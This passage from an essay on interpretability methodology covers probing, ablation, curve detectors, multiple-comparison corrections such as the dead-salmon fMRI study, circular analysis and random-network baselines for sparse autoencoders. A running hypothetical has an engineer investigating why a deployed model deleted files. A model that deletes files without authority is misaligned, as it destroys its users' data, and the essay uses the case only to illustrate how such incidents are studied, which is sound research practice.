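Neuroscientists often see this pattern as a strong sign of self-organised criticality, in which a system settles by itself at the border between activity that dies out and activity that spreads. Jonas and Kording find it very hard to attribute this property to a processor. The rhythms may reflect real repetition in the chip's work, but their frequencies and locations are by-products that are of little use for understanding how information flows. Some of the statistics that neuroscientists read as signs of how a brain works therefore also appear in a machine with a quite different design.

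Jonas and Kording also tried to infer which regions influence which, using a method called Granger causality. Despite its name, the method measures prediction. It fits two models of a signal $Y$, one based on $Y$'s own past and one that adds the past of another signal $X$:

$$Y_t = \sum_k a_k Y_{t-k} + \varepsilon_t \qquad\text{and}\qquad Y_t = \sum_k a'_k Y_{t-k} + \sum_k b_k X_{t-k} + \varepsilon'_t$$

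If the second model predicts $Y$ better, $X$ is said to Granger-cause $Y$. Jonas and Kording used a version that also takes the other recorded regions into account, with 20 past time steps and 100 trials of one millisecond for each game. Engineers know how these regions are connected, so the answers can be marked:

| Influence | Result of the analysis | On the real chip |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder on status bits | Present | Present |
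| Registers on accumulator | Present | Present |
| Between two parts of the decoder (*Donkey Kong*) | Present | Absent |
| Accumulator on registers (*Pitfall*) | Absent | Present |

(The accumulator is the register that holds the results of arithmetic.)

A common cause may explain the false link. If an unrecorded circuit drives both parts of the decoder, but one responds slightly later, the earlier part will help predict the later one without affecting it. The missed link may have carried little activity during the recording, though Jonas and Kording don't diagnose either error. Without the wiring diagram, a researcher could not have told which two answers were wrong.

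Tuning is more informative when researchers use it to form hypotheses and then test them with an intervention. In the zebrafish experiment that Benster describes, the experimenters used recordings to choose which neurons to destroy, and the results confirmed some of the expected roles and overturned another.

### Information that the task doesn't need

A probe extends the tuning curve from one unit to a whole layer. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) asked how much a probe's score depends on whether the network's task requires the property the probe predicts.

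Their networks had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. To make tense useless for this task, they kept only the 69,652 of 392,702 training pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense. They trained some networks on these pairs and others on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs, then used a probe to tell past-tense sentences from present-tense ones. In one type of network, the probe was right 82.8% of the time after training on the past-tense pairs and 82.9% of the time after ordinary training, where chance was 50%. The results were similarly close when the probe had to identify whether a sentence's subject or object was singular or plural.

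Much of the information came from the word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent individual words. The networks started with embeddings already trained on other text. In the same type of network, this time trained on the full set of pairs, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4% when Ravichander and colleagues started with random embeddings instead. A researcher who credited the sentence task with teaching the network about tense would have been largely mistaken.

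In this comparison, the probe's score was nearly the same whether or not the training task gave a network any reason to use tense, so the score can't establish whether a network uses it. The normally trained networks may still have used tense.

Ravichander and colleagues also built an artificial task that included a feature they knew was irrelevant. The network received two strings of letters and had to report whether both began with the same letter, *a* or *b*. The irrelevant feature was a *c*, inserted at a random later position in half of the strings. A probe could still detect the *c* from the network's activations well above chance. Networks with fewer internal units kept less information about the *c*, though they did the main task about equally well.

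All of these networks were small and predated the widespread use of transformers. But whatever a network's design, finding information in it doesn't show that the network uses that information, and a modern language model has much more room for incidental information. Ravichander and colleagues suggest that a probe's failure can be more informative than its success, which seems right as long as the probe could have found the property.

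Causal probing tries to test whether a model uses the information that a probe finds in its activations. The researcher alters the activations so that the probe would read a different value, such as plural instead of singular, and checks whether the model's output changes to match. As *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) explains, this method shares the problem of damage described earlier. A stronger edit may change the target property more completely, but it may also disturb other information, in which case the researcher can't tell which change affected the output.

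*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) proposes two scores for this trade-off. Completeness measures how fully an edit changes the intended property. Selectivity, used here in a different sense from the selectivity of a single neuron, measures how well the edit leaves another property unchanged. An edit that does nothing has perfect selectivity but low completeness. The overall score, reliability, is therefore the harmonic mean of the two, which is low whenever either score is low.

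A version of these scores appears in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026), which tests four editing methods on Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters, and on the much smaller Pythia-70M. Its selectivity score is

$$\mathrm{Sel} = 1 - \frac{d_{\mathrm{TV}}(p^{\text{after}}, p^{\text{before}})}{m(p^{\text{before}})}$$

where $p$ holds the probabilities that a separate probe assigns to the values of the other property, $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is half the sum of the absolute changes in them, and $m$ is the largest such distance possible. If the probe's probabilities for "present" and "past" go from 90% and 10% to 70% and 30%, the distance is 0.2 out of a possible 0.9, and the selectivity is about 0.78. With perfect completeness, the reliability would be 0.875.

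The paper's own method, HDMI, achieved perfect completeness and scored higher on reliability than the other three methods on every group of tests except one. Such scores help a researcher choose an edit, but they measure what other probes read after the edit, and a probe can read information that the model doesn't use. Only the edit's effect on the model's output is evidence that the model uses the information, and a good reliability score makes that effect easier to interpret.

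### Selective units and important units

Researchers looking for the parts of a network that matter often start with units that respond to one kind of thing. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this habit on image classifiers, with an index borrowed from neuroscience:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

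Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activity for the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average over all other classes. A unit that averages 9 for cats and 1 for everything else scores 0.8. A unit that responds only to cats scores 1, and one with the same average for every class scores 0.

Morcos and colleagues set each unit to zero in turn and measured how much worse the network became. In a separate check, setting units to their average did more harm than setting them to zero. If selective units matter more, a unit's selectivity index should predict the damage. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In networks trained on small photographs in ten classes it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less, although nearly all of this negative relationship came from the early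 layers. In a larger network trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, removing selective units also did no more damage than removing others.

The index may partly explain this result, since it gives a low score to a unit with a little information about every class. But Morcos and colleagues found much the same with mutual information, which does count that information. The measure of damage seems to me a more serious problem. Removing a unit that responds only to cats can affect the network's performance on cats and leave the other classes almost untouched, so the overall score may barely change even if the unit is vital for cats. Other parts of the network may also compensate for the removal, as McGrath and colleagues found in language models. Morcos and colleagues tested selectivity for whole classes, and they say their results might not carry over to features such as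 edges.

According to *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), Ukita found in 2018 that removing units strongly selective for orientation hurt an image classifier more than removing weakly selective ones. The same paper criticises this line of research for relying on removing single units. Removing single units can test whether a trained network depends on its selective units, but not whether it needed to develop them.

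Leavitt and Morcos addressed the second question by adding a term to the training objective to discourage class selectivity, as *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) recounts. The networks didn't need class selectivity to perform well, and in some cases learning it impaired them. A follow-up found that less selective networks coped better with natural corruption of the images. This is stronger evidence than the removals, but a network that did learn selective units may still rely on them.

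### Neurons that detect curves

With language models, researchers often skip the tuning curve and look only at the inputs that activate a unit most. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed how this can mislead. They collected the sentences that most strongly activated chosen neurons in BERT, an early transformer. The patterns they found seemed consistent but were illusory, partly because any common collection of text covers only a small fraction of possible English sentences. They recommend repeating the experiment on several collections.

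Researchers can make the same mistake with image classifiers. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) argue in *Curve Detectors* that one neuron in InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories, detects curves at a certain orientation, and that it is one of a family of ten neurons that each detect curves at a different orientation. Many of the images that activate this neuron most strongly are of clocks, so a hasty researcher would label it a clock detector.

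The claim that a neuron detects curves includes three narrower claims. The first is that curves themselves activate the neuron, rather than something that tends to accompany them. The second is that the neuron responds to curves of many sizes, colours and textures, and the third is that it has no second, unrelated function. Each of these could be false while the others were true, so they were tested separately.

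In one test, Cammarata labelled more than 800 patches of ordinary photographs by hand, without seeing how strongly each had activated the neuron. His labels matched its activity well. Strong activations almost always came from curves, but they are rare. When Cammarata and colleagues used the proportions of his labels at each level of activity to estimate where curves fall across all of ImageNet, most appeared to produce a weak response or none. They attribute this at least partly to labelling errors and the rarity of curves. When they weighted each patch by its contribution to the neuron's average output, clear and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of that output. They regard this figure as conservative, but it leaves much of the output unexplained.

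Drawn images gave Cammarata and colleagues better control than photographs. Curves appear alongside clocks and wheels in photographs, but a researcher can draw a curve on its own and change only its radius or orientation. Simple drawings of curves activated the neurons by up to 24 standard deviations more than the average photograph. When the researchers rotated the images, each neuron's response peaked near its preferred orientation, and as it faded, another neuron's response grew. The less a drawn angle resembled a curve, the less it activated the neurons. The drawings also exposed a weakness, because barely visible changes could alter the response by several standard deviations.

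The engineer with the deleted files could do the same for her component. It is active on texts about urgent deadlines, but such texts also tend to contain short commands, dates and worried customers. She could write calm messages that mention deadlines and frantic messages that don't, and see which activate the component. The test would take an afternoon and might well change how she labels the component.

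Cammarata and colleagues could also check their account against the weights. Before its final cutoff at zero, a neuron's activation is a weighted sum of the activations in the previous layer:

$$z = \sum_i w_i a_i + b$$

Each product $w_i a_i$ is therefore the exact contribution of one earlier neuron. Cammarata and colleagues turned these contributions into pictures and saw that the neuron responded to curves in the photographs, including faint ones that Cammarata had missed while sorting. In a photograph of a clock, this method can distinguish the rim's contribution from the numerals'.

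*Curve Circuits* (2021) went further and worked out the algorithm from the weights. Early neurons detect edges, later ones combine these into lines and slight curves, and the curve detectors respond to lines tangent to their preferred curve. The researchers then used this account to set the weights of an artificial network by hand. Its curve neurons responded much like those in the trained network over a range of radii and orientations, but coped less well with colours and textures. An engineer's explanation of a chip module would likewise be enough to build a working version of it.

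Even this evidence mostly concerns what makes the neurons respond. The causal claim in *Curve Detectors* is that curves cause the neurons' activity, and the paper doesn't show what that activity contributes to the network's final answer. Showing that would require tracing the weights forward to the categories, or removing the neurons and seeing which photographs the network gets wrong. One of the best-studied examples in the field therefore shows what information the neurons carry but not how the network uses it, though a detector this elaborate probably has some use.

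Together, the tuning curves of the ten neurons also leave two large gaps in the range of curve orientations. Neurons that respond to two different orientations help to fill them. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) later used sparse autoencoders to find features that fill such gaps. This suggests that a search through single neurons had missed curve detectors that the network spreads over several neurons.

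Looking for curves requires knowing what a curve is, just as looking for adders on the chip would require knowing what an adder is. But interpretability researchers have also found features they didn't expect. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes fifteen neurons in InceptionV1 that respond to fine detail on one side of an image patch and coarse detail on the other. The researchers found them by going through the early layers systematically.

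This approach is slow. Cammarata and colleagues expected to spend about a week on the curve family, but it took them months. They say the basics of a neuron family are usually clear at a glance. Their first impression of the curve family was right, but a first impression also made the neuron look like a clock detector.

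## Chance findings when thousands of places are tested

A lesion or a tuning curve describes a part that the researcher has already chosen, often by searching through thousands of others. A search that large will produce some impressive results even where there is no real effect.

The p-value of a result is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large. A p-value of 0.001 is good evidence if the researcher picked the place before seeing the data, but much weaker evidence if she picked it because its p-value was 0.001. She can infer a real effect from a significant result only if she tested no other places or has allowed for all the others she tested.

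### A dead salmon in a scanner

Bennett, Baird and colleagues showed what can happen without that premise by scanning a dead salmon. They presented the experiment on a 2009 conference poster, *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, and in a 2010 paper of the same name.

The subject was a single salmon, about 18 inches long, which "was not alive at the time of scanning". The researchers showed it 48 photographs of people in social situations and asked it which emotion each person must have been feeling. The photographs came in 12 blocks of four, and each block lasted ten seconds, with 12 seconds of rest after it. The scanner recorded 140 images of the whole volume, one every 2.5 seconds. (The poster lists 15 photographs at ten seconds each, which fits the length of the scan better. The main results are the same in both.)

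For each voxel, Bennett and colleagues compared the signal during the photographs with the signal during rest. They counted a voxel as active if its p-value was below 0.001 and it was in a cluster of at least three adjacent voxels below that threshold. A sizeable minority of published studies of people used similar thresholds at the time. Sixteen of the 8,064 voxels in the salmon met both criteria. One cluster of 81 cubic millimetres lay in the brain cavity, and a smaller one lay in the upper spinal column. When the researchers corrected for the number of tests, no voxel remained significant, even after they relaxed the permitted error rate from 0.05 to 0.25.

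### What chance predicts

If no voxel responds to the photographs, each one still has a one in a thousand chance of passing. About eight voxels ($8{,}064 \times 0.001$) should therefore pass by luck, before the rule about neighbours. For $m$ independent tests at a threshold $\alpha$, the probability of at least one false positive, known as the family-wise error rate, is

$$1 - (1-\alpha)^m$$

If there is no real effect and the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false positive at $\alpha = 0.001$ reaches 5% after 52 tests and 99.97% after 8,064. A typical human scan has about 130,000 voxels.

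The rule about neighbours gives less protection than it seems to. Three particular voxels would pass together only once in a billion scans if they were independent, but the software had smoothed the images, as is standard practice, so neighbouring voxels were not independent. Smoothing replaces each voxel's value with a weighted average of its surroundings, so a chance rise in one voxel also raises its neighbours' values. False positives therefore come in clumps, much as real responses do.

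Clumping also helps explain how 16 voxels could pass when chance predicts eight, because false positives that occur in groups make the total vary more from scan to scan. In addition, Bennett and colleagues did not correct for the similarity between successive images, which can make p-values too small.

No fixed cluster size is right for every data set. Many researchers used a threshold of 0.001 with at least ten adjacent voxels, and justified it with a study from 1995. Bennett, Wolford and Miller (2009) object in *The principled control of false positives in neuroimaging* that this study examined flat slices, whereas modern analyses search whole volumes. They cite one experiment in which ten voxels gave adequate protection against false positives and another that required 81.

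### Corrections and their costs

The simplest correction is Bonferroni's, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. To keep the family-wise error rate in the salmon scan at 0.05, each voxel would have to pass a threshold of $0.05/8{,}064$, or about 0.000006. The correction works whether or not the tests are independent, because the chance of at least one false positive can't exceed the sum of the separate chances. But when neighbouring voxels have nearly identical signals, the threshold is stricter than necessary.

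Other methods use the data to set a fairer threshold. Gaussian random field theory, which Bennett and colleagues used for the salmon, estimates how smooth the images are and calculates how high peaks would reach in equally smooth noise. A permutation test shuffles the labels "photograph" and "rest" many times and records the largest difference anywhere in the brain after each shuffle. The threshold is the value that only 5% of these recorded differences exceed.

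All of these methods guard against even one false positive. A researcher who expects hundreds of true results may tolerate a few false ones, and can instead control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results she reports. The usual method, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

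where $q$ is the permitted rate. The researcher then reports the $k$ smallest. Suppose ten tests give p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.012 and 0.030, and six above 0.2. Four pass an uncorrected threshold of 0.05, but only the first passes Bonferroni's threshold of 0.005. With $q = 0.05$, the limits for the first four are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015 and 0.020, so Benjamini-Hochberg keeps three.

Any brain activity reported in a dead fish is false, so the false discovery rate equals the probability of reporting any activity at all. When there is no real activity to find, controlling the false discovery rate therefore protects against false positives about as well as family-wise control does. At a permitted rate of 0.25, though, up to a quarter of dead salmon scans could still report activity.

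Bennett, Wolford and Miller measured how much real signal is missed after correction, using a simulated image of 100 by 100 pixels with random noise throughout and a real signal in a central square of 50 by 50. The counts below are calculated from the percentages they report, except for the 375 false positives, which is the number expected by chance.

| Method, at a level of 0.05 | Real pixels detected (of 2,500) | False positives (of 7,500) |
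|---|---|---|
| No correction | 2,000 | about 375 |
| False discovery rate | 1,350 | about 70 |
| Bonferroni | 400 | 0 |

Bonferroni's correction missed 84% of the signal. A researcher who considers that too great a loss can allow a higher rate of false positives, as the paper points out, and readers will still know what the rate is.

False positives also do harm, as Miller had seen himself. As a graduate student, he compared brain activity during true and false memories. None of his results remained significant after correction, and he never published them, while another group published a similar comparison using a lenient, uncorrected threshold. The three researchers say that later studies reported various other patterns, nearly all without correction, and were hard to replicate. This is only one side's account, but it fits their general point that a later study can find an effect that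 an earlier one missed, whereas a failure to replicate is hard to publish.

The salmon does not discredit imaging studies that correct their statistics and replicate. Bennett, Wolford and Miller acknowledge that it concerns a single subject. Most studies combine many people, and noise would rarely put a false positive in the same place in a second group. One fish also cannot show what share of published findings is false, since that depends on how often there was a real effect to find. The science blogger Neuroskeptic, in *Brain Scans*, complains that people cite the salmon in broad discussions of the limits of fMRI, although the study made a technical point. The same article quotes Martha Farah, who concluded in 2014 that errors such as uncorrected testing compromised a substantial minority of imaging research.

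### Measuring an effect where it looked largest

Even when a voxel passes a proper correction, its effect may be much smaller than it appears. *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition* (Vul, Harris and colleagues, 2009) investigated results such as a correlation of 0.88, in 13 people, between activity in one brain area and distress at social rejection. Noisy measurements limit how high a correlation can normally go. If repeated personality tests correlate with each other at about 0.8 and repeated brain measurements at about 0.7, even two perfectly related traits should show a correlation of only about $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.7} \approx 0.75$, but many published correlations were higher.

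Vul and colleagues surveyed researchers about how they had calculated the correlations between brain activity and behaviour in 55 papers, and received answers for 53. For 28 papers, the researchers had correlated every voxel's activity with the behavioural score, kept the voxels with the highest correlations, and reported the correlation in those voxels from the same data. This selection favours voxels whose noise happened to match the behaviour, so the reported correlations are too high. In the same year, Kriegeskorte and colleagues described this kind of error as circular analysis, or "double dipping".

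Vul and colleagues simulated ten people, giving each 10,000 voxels of random noise and a random behavioural score. They selected the voxels that correlated positively with the score at a p-value below 0.01, which with ten people requires a correlation above about 0.7. The average activity of the selected voxels then correlated very highly with the score. They repeated the procedure with real data from a weather station in Alaska and 3,315 stocks and other securities over ten trading days. The selected securities had a correlation of −0.87 with the temperature.

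Circular analysis can create an apparent double dissociation. In a study of jealousy that Vul and colleagues discuss, the researchers selected one brain area because its activity correlated with jealousy in men, and another because its activity correlated with jealousy in women. The correlation in the first area was 0.88 in men and −0.03 in women, while in the second it was −0.07 in men and 0.88 in women. Selection inflated only the two high figures, so random data could have produced the same pattern.

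The error can also occur without a correlation. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes a researcher who finds no overall change in a group of neurons after a manipulation, then splits the neurons by their earlier activity. Those that started low now seem to have become more active, but some of them had probably started low by chance and would have risen without the manipulation.

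Nichols and Poline (2009), in *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) "Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies"*, called the critique overstated and its main points already familiar. Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agreed that the correlations were grossly inflated, but mainly blamed small samples combined with strict thresholds. With 13 people, a correlation must reach about 0.8 to be significant at p < 0.001, so a study of that size can detect a true correlation of 0.4 only by overestimating it. A stricter correction for multiple tests makes the overestimate larger.

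Independent data solve the problem, whichever cause matters more. A researcher can choose a region by anatomy, without looking at the behavioural scores, or can select voxels using half of the scans and measure the effect in the other half. Because the noise in the two halves is independent, the noise that influenced the selection does not systematically inflate the effect measured in the second half.

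### Searching a neural network

A neural network has no scanner noise, so chance findings come from the selection of texts instead. Apart from small rounding differences, the same input produces the same activations every time, so if a feature is more active on one text than on another, the difference is real. But the engineer with the deleted files wants to know how runs that end in deletions generally differ from other runs, and she has only a sample of each. If more of the customers in the deletion sample happened to write in French, features for French will appear to be connected with deleting files.

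Suppose she compares the average activity of each of a sparse autoencoder's 65,536 features in 50 deletion runs and 50 ordinary ones. Even if no feature is related to deletions, about 66 will pass a significance threshold of 0.001. If activity roughly follows a bell curve, the largest chance difference will usually be more than 0.8 standard deviations, which psychologists conventionally call a large effect.

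She will then read the labels of the 66 features and look for one that makes sense. If one feature in fifty has a label that suggests a motive, such as haste or resentment, there is about a 74% chance that at least one of the 66 does. The label makes that feature seem a likely cause, but features that passed by chance are as likely to have such labels as any others.

Repeating the tests on new runs rules out most of these false positives. Now suppose 20 of the features really are connected with deletions, and each test has an 80% chance of detecting a real connection.

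| | Connected features | Unconnected features |
|---|---|---|
| In the dictionary | 20 | 65,516 |
| Pass at 0.001 in the first set of runs | 16 | about 66 |
| Pass at 0.001 again in the fresh set | about 13 | about 0.07 |

After the first search, four out of five candidates are false. After the second test, nearly all the remaining candidates are real, although she has lost seven of the original 20. The fresh runs also estimate each candidate's effect without the inflation from the first search.

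Correcting for many tests is usually easier in interpretability than in brain imaging, because running a model on more text is cheaper than scanning more people. A Bonferroni correction for all 65,536 features requires only about 4.3 times as many inputs as a single test at 0.05, by a standard calculation, for the same 80% chance of detecting a given effect. The blog post *statistical suggestions for mech interp research and beyond* recommends that interpretability researchers with a p-value between 0.01 and 0.05 collect more data and aim for less than 0.001. The post reports that psychology findings with p-values of 0.005 or less replicated 74% of the time, compared with 28% for those between 0.005 and 0.05. But the engineer can't easily collect more data if the model has deleted files only three times. With very large samples, even tiny, unimportant associations become statistically significant.

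Circular analysis is also possible in research on neural networks. Suppose a researcher ablates every attention head in a model on the same 50 prompts, picks the five heads with the largest effects, and reports those effects. The effects of those heads will probably be smaller on new prompts. It is just as circular to label a feature from the texts that activate it most and then present those texts as evidence for the label.

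### Held-out data that aren't new

The second set of inputs helps only if it is independent of the first. *Statistical suggestions for mech interp research and beyond* describes running a small language model on 50 test questions and recording its activations at every token (the short pieces of text that a model processes), which gave more than 10,000 examples. A classifier then had to identify which of the 50 responses each token came from. It was right on more than 90% of held-out tokens, compared with about 2% by chance.

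This was possible because neighbouring tokens have similar activations, so a held-out token usually had near copies in the training data. A probe for whether the model represents its own answer as wrong could succeed in the same way, by identifying each response and memorising whether its answer was correct. To prevent this, the researcher has to hold out whole responses. The engineer should likewise keep all of a customer's runs together, in either the training data or the test data.

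Dependence between data points also distorts p-values. In the post's example, there are 20 responses with 10,000 data points each. If a relationship is positive in 11 responses and negative in nine, there is little reason to believe in a general trend. But if a researcher pools the data points, the result looks like 110,000 observations against 90,000, which would be overwhelming evidence if they were independent. Correcting for the number of features can't fix this, because the p-values being corrected are already wrong.

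### Corrections in interpretability research

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recreates the salmon experiment in a version of BERT with random weights. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through the network and tested whether patterns of activity in each layer correlated with whether the review was positive or negative. Several patterns did at an uncorrected threshold of 0.05. The paper calls this the easy case, because correcting for multiple tests removes these correlations, and focuses more on explanations that fit random networks for other reasons.

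Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, controlled the false discovery rate for features of Pythia-70M. From a dictionary of 32,768 features, Enkhbayar took the 512 most active and tested which ones help to distinguish positive from negative film reviews, using 4,096 sentences. The method gives each feature a "knockoff", an artificial variable that has the same correlations with the other features but adds no information about the reviews. A classifier receives the features and the knockoffs together, and each feature's score is

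$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde{\beta}_j|$$

where $\beta_j$ is the classifier's weight on the feature and $\tilde{\beta}_j$ its weight on the knockoff. A useless feature is as likely to score below zero as above it. The number of strongly negative scores therefore shows roughly how many useless features have strongly positive ones. Enkhbayar used the lowest threshold $t$ that satisfied

$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le 0.1$$

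and selected 129 features.

Enkhbayar's conclusion that the remaining 75% are noise or spurious correlations doesn't follow. A useful feature can miss the threshold because its effect is weak, or because the classifier relied on a similar feature instead. The guarantee also assumes that a bell-curve model describes the features well enough, which is doubtful for features that are often zero. Enkhbayar measured the classifier's reported accuracy of 77.4% on the same sentences used to train it.

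It is unclear how often interpretability papers correct for multiple testing. Enkhbayar writes that the field lacks principled methods for the problem, and *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review, lists multiple-testing methods for screening thousands of neurons among the things statisticians could develop. *Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026) audited interpretability papers for a related omission, the lack of a section stating the assumptions behind their causal claims. None of the ten papers read closely had such a section, and neither did any of the 30 that two people coded from titles, abstracts and publication details. But the ten were not chosen at random, abstracts rarely contain such sections, and the audits did not count statistical corrections. Some claims hardly need a correction. InceptionV1's curve detectors, for instance, responded so strongly to drawn curves that the result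 would pass any correction.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026) show in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that a search for features can use careful statistics. They searched models from the GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 families for features associated with eleven tasks, using 7,063 prompts and the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. They then measured the effects of interventions on a separate set of 1,755 prompts.

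Even after a careful search, the strength of an association poorly predicted the effect of an intervention. For example, Gemma-2-9B continues "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Ablating the feature with the strongest association barely changed this probability, while ablating the 23rd-ranked feature raised it to 0.403, even though the change to the activations was only a quarter as large. Guo and colleagues chose this example after the main analysis, using a rule that required such a contrast, so it may not be typical.

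Their overall results point the same way. For each intervention, they calculated

$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(H)^\top \nabla F(H)\right]$$

where $\Delta(H)$ is the change made to the activations $H$, and $\nabla F(H)$ is the sensitivity of the model's output to small changes in them. The product approximates the intervention's effect on one prompt, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages it over prompts. Among ablations of single features that had any effect, predictions from this sensitivity had the right sign 91 to 97% of the time. Predictions from a probe, which uses only the association between activations and output, had the right sign 17 to 35% of the time. Part of the gap may arise because a probe that reads only the last position in the text predicts no change for a feature that is active only earlier.

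## Explanations that also fit untrained networks

Good statistics keep a researcher from reporting patterns that appeared in her sample by chance. She can still report a real pattern that recurs in new data but has little to do with what the network learned.

A researcher can test an explanation by running the same method on a null model, a comparison system that lacks the mechanism she believes she has found. The usual choice is a network with the same architecture but random weights. Because it is untrained, it can't have learned to recognise sarcasm or recall capital cities. If the method produces an equally good explanation for this network, the original explanation is not evidence of learning in the trained one.

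An early use of this control tested saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a classifier's decision. As *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recounts, Adebayo and colleagues found in 2018 that such maps can still look plausible after the classifier's weights have been replaced with random ones. This could happen if a method mostly traces outlines in the photograph. It would then highlight the outline of a bird whatever the weights are, and the map would look like a good explanation of the answer "bird".

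### Readable features in random language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the control to sparse autoencoders. They used language models from the Pythia family with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and trained autoencoders on five versions of each model:

- the finished model;
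- the model as it was before its first training step;
- a model whose weights are random numbers with the same mean and variance as the trained weights;
- a similar random model that keeps the trained word embeddings;
- the finished model with fresh random numbers in place of an embedding each time a word occurs, so that no word looks the same twice.

They expected the method to fail on the last version, which served as a check on the scoring.

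The researchers drew 100 features at random from each autoencoder. A language model wrote a label for each feature from the texts that activated it most. The model was then given texts with certain tokens marked, and used the label to judge whether those tokens activated the feature. The score is the probability that the model ranks a true example above a false one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

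In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the label scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the version with inconsistent embeddings stayed near chance. Common measures of reconstruction quality showed broadly the same pattern. The gap in label scores between trained and random versions was wider in the smallest models, where the random versions scored relatively low. The failure isn't universal, since Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that such scores distinguish a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

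In one of the random models, the labelling model described a feature in layer 20 as nouns for people or entities with authority over something. But the feature detects the token "Stark". Its top examples include an orchestra in Starkville, a company called Stark Raving Solutions and the comic-book hero Tony Stark. The label sounds like a concept that an advanced model might well have, so an investigator who saw only the label would have no reason to doubt it.

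A random network can contain a "Stark" detector because it treats each word consistently. Heap and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model of a layer's input,

$$\mathbf{x} = D\mathbf{z} + \text{noise}$$

where $\mathbf{z}$ is a long list that is mostly zeros and records which items are present, and the columns of $D$ give each item a direction. If a layer multiplies this input by a random matrix $W$, the result is

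$$W\mathbf{x} = (WD)\mathbf{z} + W(\text{noise})$$

The directions have changed but the list $\mathbf{z}$ has not, so a sparse autoencoder can still look for its items in the new directions. Real layers also apply nonlinear functions, and in toy experiments random layers seemed to make their inputs look sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open how much of the result comes from structure that random layers preserve and how much from structure the layers add.

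Results from chess networks offer some support for the idea that the structure comes from the words themselves. Karvonen and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders extracted meaningful structure much better from trained chess networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues point out that a rare word usually has a rare meaning, but a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, needn't be rare or correspond to any single item in the input.

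The trained language models did have something that the random ones lacked. Heap and colleagues measured how widely a feature's activity spreads over different tokens, using the entropy

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

where $p_t$ is token $t$'s share of the feature's activity in its most activating texts. A feature that responds only to "Stark" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In trained models, the entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if features there were more abstract. In random models it was usually lower and did not rise.

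Entropy alone can't measure abstraction, because the version with inconsistent embeddings had the highest entropy even though no label described its features well. A feature is better evidence of abstraction if it responds to many different tokens and still has an accurate label, and only the trained models had such features. An average label score doesn't show this difference, because a feature that detects one token can score as highly as one that detects a complex idea. Heap and colleagues therefore criticise the score, but they don't claim that sparse autoencoders find nothing of value in trained models.

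### Random dictionaries for a trained model

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) reversed the comparison by keeping the language model trained, mainly using Gemma-2-2B, and making parts of the sparse autoencoder random. The autoencoder's encoder determines when each feature is active, and its decoder gives each feature a direction in the model's activations. In one baseline they fixed the decoder at its random starting values, and in another they fixed the encoder. In a looser baseline, the decoder's directions could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions.

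The paper's main claim is that these baselines match fully trained autoencoders. The baselines scored 0.87 against the autoencoders' 0.90 for the accuracy of feature labels, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting a concept with a single feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts. A successful edit might change the country the model gives for Paris to Japan while leaving the language it gives for Parisians as French.

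"Random" is a generous description of the looser baseline, however. Let $\mathbf{u}$ be a feature's random starting direction and $\mathbf{v}$ any direction at right angles to it, both of length one. The direction

$$\mathbf{d} = 0.8\,\mathbf{u} + 0.6\,\mathbf{v}$$

satisfies the limit, and its similarity to $\mathbf{v}$ is 0.6. The activations in Gemma-2-2B have 2,304 dimensions, where the similarity between two random directions is typically about $1/\sqrt{2304}$, or 0.02. Training can therefore bring a feature far closer to a useful direction than chance would, without ever breaking the limit.

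The fully frozen baselines are cleaner controls, and several of their scores were clearly worse. At the same sparsity, a trained autoencoder explained 85% of the variance in the activations, the looser baseline 79%, and the frozen baselines 58% and 60%. On editing facts, the fully trained autoencoder scored about 0.72 to 0.74, and the version with a frozen decoder scored 0.57 to 0.62. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of features had label scores above 0.7. These tests therefore seem to measure some of what the autoencoder learned.

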